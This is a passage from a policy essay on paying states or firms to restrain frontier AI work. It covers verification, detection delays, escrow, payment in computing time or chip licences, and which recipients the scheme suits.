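The best reply is that a stolen secret or hidden model loses value as others advance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that if leading research groups stop publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders will learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Secrets that states have already obtained might also be out of date. A model also needs chips to run, so sealing the chips limits the model's use.

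This reply works best while the frontier is moving, because a copied method does not fall further behind if the leaders have paused. It fails for a discovery that is dangerous as soon as one group has it.

Plan A is designed to make at least the computing power reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that a rival would control, and data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its home territory. A third country would presumably want far more than US$600 million to host data centres that a great power had the right to destroy.

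### Detection may come too late

Six months may be too long even if the verifier eventually finds everything. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source of progress disappears as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

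But in the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months while both sides pause, so a secret restart becomes faster the longer the agreement lasts. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. A breach like the host's would then be discovered after the other side had lost its lead.

In Gan's main example, both countries gain enough from the pause until month 18.9 to pay for the monitoring it needs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that money for faster detection might help more than larger tranches.

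A chip cap removes much of the growth that shortens the response time. The host also has far less computing power than the follower in the model. The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic about the risk from concealed projects of this kind. It assumes that China might hide 1.5 per cent of its computing power and calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The estimates differ largely because one concerns a country that restarts everything and the other a country limited to what it can hide, and a payment agreement needs a plan for both cases.

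### States may build in order to be paid

Justen warns that states expecting payment for slowing down could speed up first to gain bargaining power. Carbon credits created the same problem at some HCFC-22 plants.

Some of these threats would be credible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other middle powers could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

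The payers can set a cut-off date before they announce the scheme, as the Fund did for HCFC factories, and pay only for chips installed by then. The draft pays US$3,000 per chip over four years, so if a chip costs US$30,000, building a data centre just to qualify would lose money. Announcing a plan to build one costs almost nothing, however, so the payers should never reward such a plan.

The threat is weak for poorer countries in any case. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* cites high public debt and limited room in their budgets for AI industrial policy.

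### Payers may default or change their minds

The host also has reason to doubt the payers. The fuel oil promised to North Korea arrived late, and US AI policy has been no steadier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the US "diffusion rule" on exports of advanced chips before it took effect. In 2026 the same administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

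Escrow works well for cash because once the payers have deposited US$600 million, a new government cannot cancel the payment by leaving it out of its next budget. The bank should be outside the payers' jurisdiction, because sanctions could otherwise freeze the account. It should also release each tranche once the verifier certifies the milestone, without another political vote.

Escrow cannot secure computing time or model access, because somebody has to keep supplying them. Justen raises a deeper problem, which he leaves unsolved. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences. Other states might refuse even a deal they would like simply because they believed their counterpart could reach that position.

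### The leaders have too much to gain

The Multilateral Fund has allocated US$4.5 billion since 1991. In February 2026, Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* put American technology companies' expected AI investment for the year at about US$650 billion. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of about US$725 billion in 2026. At that rate, the four companies would spend the Fund's 35-year total in a little over two days and the draft agreement's US$600 million in about seven hours.

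A payer would have to put a large part of the expected gain at risk. Suppose a secret project would earn its owner US$10 billion after costs and has a 50% chance of being discovered. Deterring the project with money alone would take at least US$20 billion, more than four times everything the Fund has allocated. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might refuse any sum.

The best reply is that leaders may restrain themselves for other reasons. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose to race or pause. A state that fears catastrophe enough may prefer a "safe loss", in which its rival wins but the loser comes to no harm, to a dangerous race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In its model, a firm can pause and count on its rival's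 wish to avoid disaster.

Each leader's main reward for restraint, then, is the other side's restraint. Money could still help a little. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share AI's gains makes losing the race less damaging, and so reduces the pressure to take risks.

### Paying in computing time

Computing time looks better than cash as a form of payment in some ways. A cloud provider can meter it by the hour and cut it off on the day of a breach, while the payers cannot recover cash that the host has spent. Dennis and colleagues note that providers can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access. But the host may value cash more, because it can spend the money on hospitals or roads.

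The payment could fund the activity it is meant to prevent. At US$2 per chip-hour, a US$35 million tranche buys 17.5 million chip-hours, or about 8,000 chips running for a whole quarter, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 25% of the ceiling in the first quarter, but by the seventh quarter the ceiling falls to 1.9 × 10²⁵, so a single tranche could pay for a run that breaches the agreement.

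The payers could supply computing time only for running existing models. Justen thinks this kind of monitored access is realistic, and suggests sharing models one to three generations old or limiting how fast they run. Cloud providers would have to classify each customer's work to enforce the restriction. Even then, an older model could help the host's researchers write code or design experiments, so the payment would still add to the host's capability. The US "Atoms for Peace" programme is a precedent for this worry. It shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s and, as Justen notes, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

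Cutting off the service could also harm people who had no part in the breach. If clinics relied on the models, the payers might hesitate to switch them off, and the host would know this. If the payers cut off access over an unrelated dispute, the host would lose its payment despite complying. It might then be worse off than before the agreement, because it had built its services around a supplier it could not replace.

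Competition also weakens the threat, because a host that can download a nearly equivalent model loses little when an American company cuts it off. In September 2026 Xi Jinping proposed that the BRICS+ countries build open-source AI together, with pooled computing and shared models, according to Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal*. The United States has its own reason to avoid conditions. Its export programme aims to persuade countries to adopt American AI before China's, according to Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program*. Demanding restraint would make the American offer less attractive.

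Control over when chips are delivered may give payers more leverage over a chip host than cash or cloud time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) compared data-centre costs across countries and found that, for a US facility, a one-year delay cost more than a doubling of electricity prices and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. Payers could therefore release export licences each quarter as the host met its milestones, which would cost them little because the host buys the chips. But payers cannot cut off a delivered chip as they can a cloud account, and each shipment would increase the computing power available to the host if it defected. Deliveries would have to stay within the chip cap, either replacing old equipment or filling an allowance that the parties had agreed in advance.

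A sensible draft would therefore combine cash in escrow, which the host can rely on, with chip licences or restricted cloud time, which the payers can stop. There should be enough cash to give the host a reason to comply even if a change of policy ends the other benefits.

### Recipients for whom the method looks usable

Chip hosts are the best fit because they have large, visible sites, need foreign suppliers, and can keep earning money from permitted uses. The United States already has agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that pair Gulf money with American technology. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that these partnerships vary widely in how they divide control over operations between the United States and the host. Such agreements could include a verified training ceiling. Neither Gulf state would be likely to change its policy for US$35 million a quarter, so the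 reward would have to be mainly chips.

States without frontier developers have less to give up, and paying them to stop projects they could not afford would waste money. They can still help by registering imported chips, reporting large data centres and refusing to host training runs that another country has banned. The payers could fund the staff and equipment for this work, much as the Fund finances ozone offices. These governments also want something in return, and in February 2026, 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which calls for the world to share AI equitably, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026).

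Firms that rent out computing power or develop models some way behind the leaders could receive payments. A government could pay a cloud company to refuse large training runs and let inspectors see its workload records. But the company's customers could move to a competitor, so the payment would achieve little without a law binding every provider in the country. The government would also need to know that the company was not about to retire the chips anyway.

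The method does not suit the United States, China or their leading developers, except perhaps as a small part of an agreement in which both countries accept limits. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop its most advanced work. China might demand some control over American AI, because otherwise the United States could break the deal and leave China with little in return for stopping. Benefits alone might also fail to persuade a group of middle powers that wanted its own frontier model to avoid depending on either country. Cash would not make the group independent, and computing time on someone else's chips would make it more dependent.
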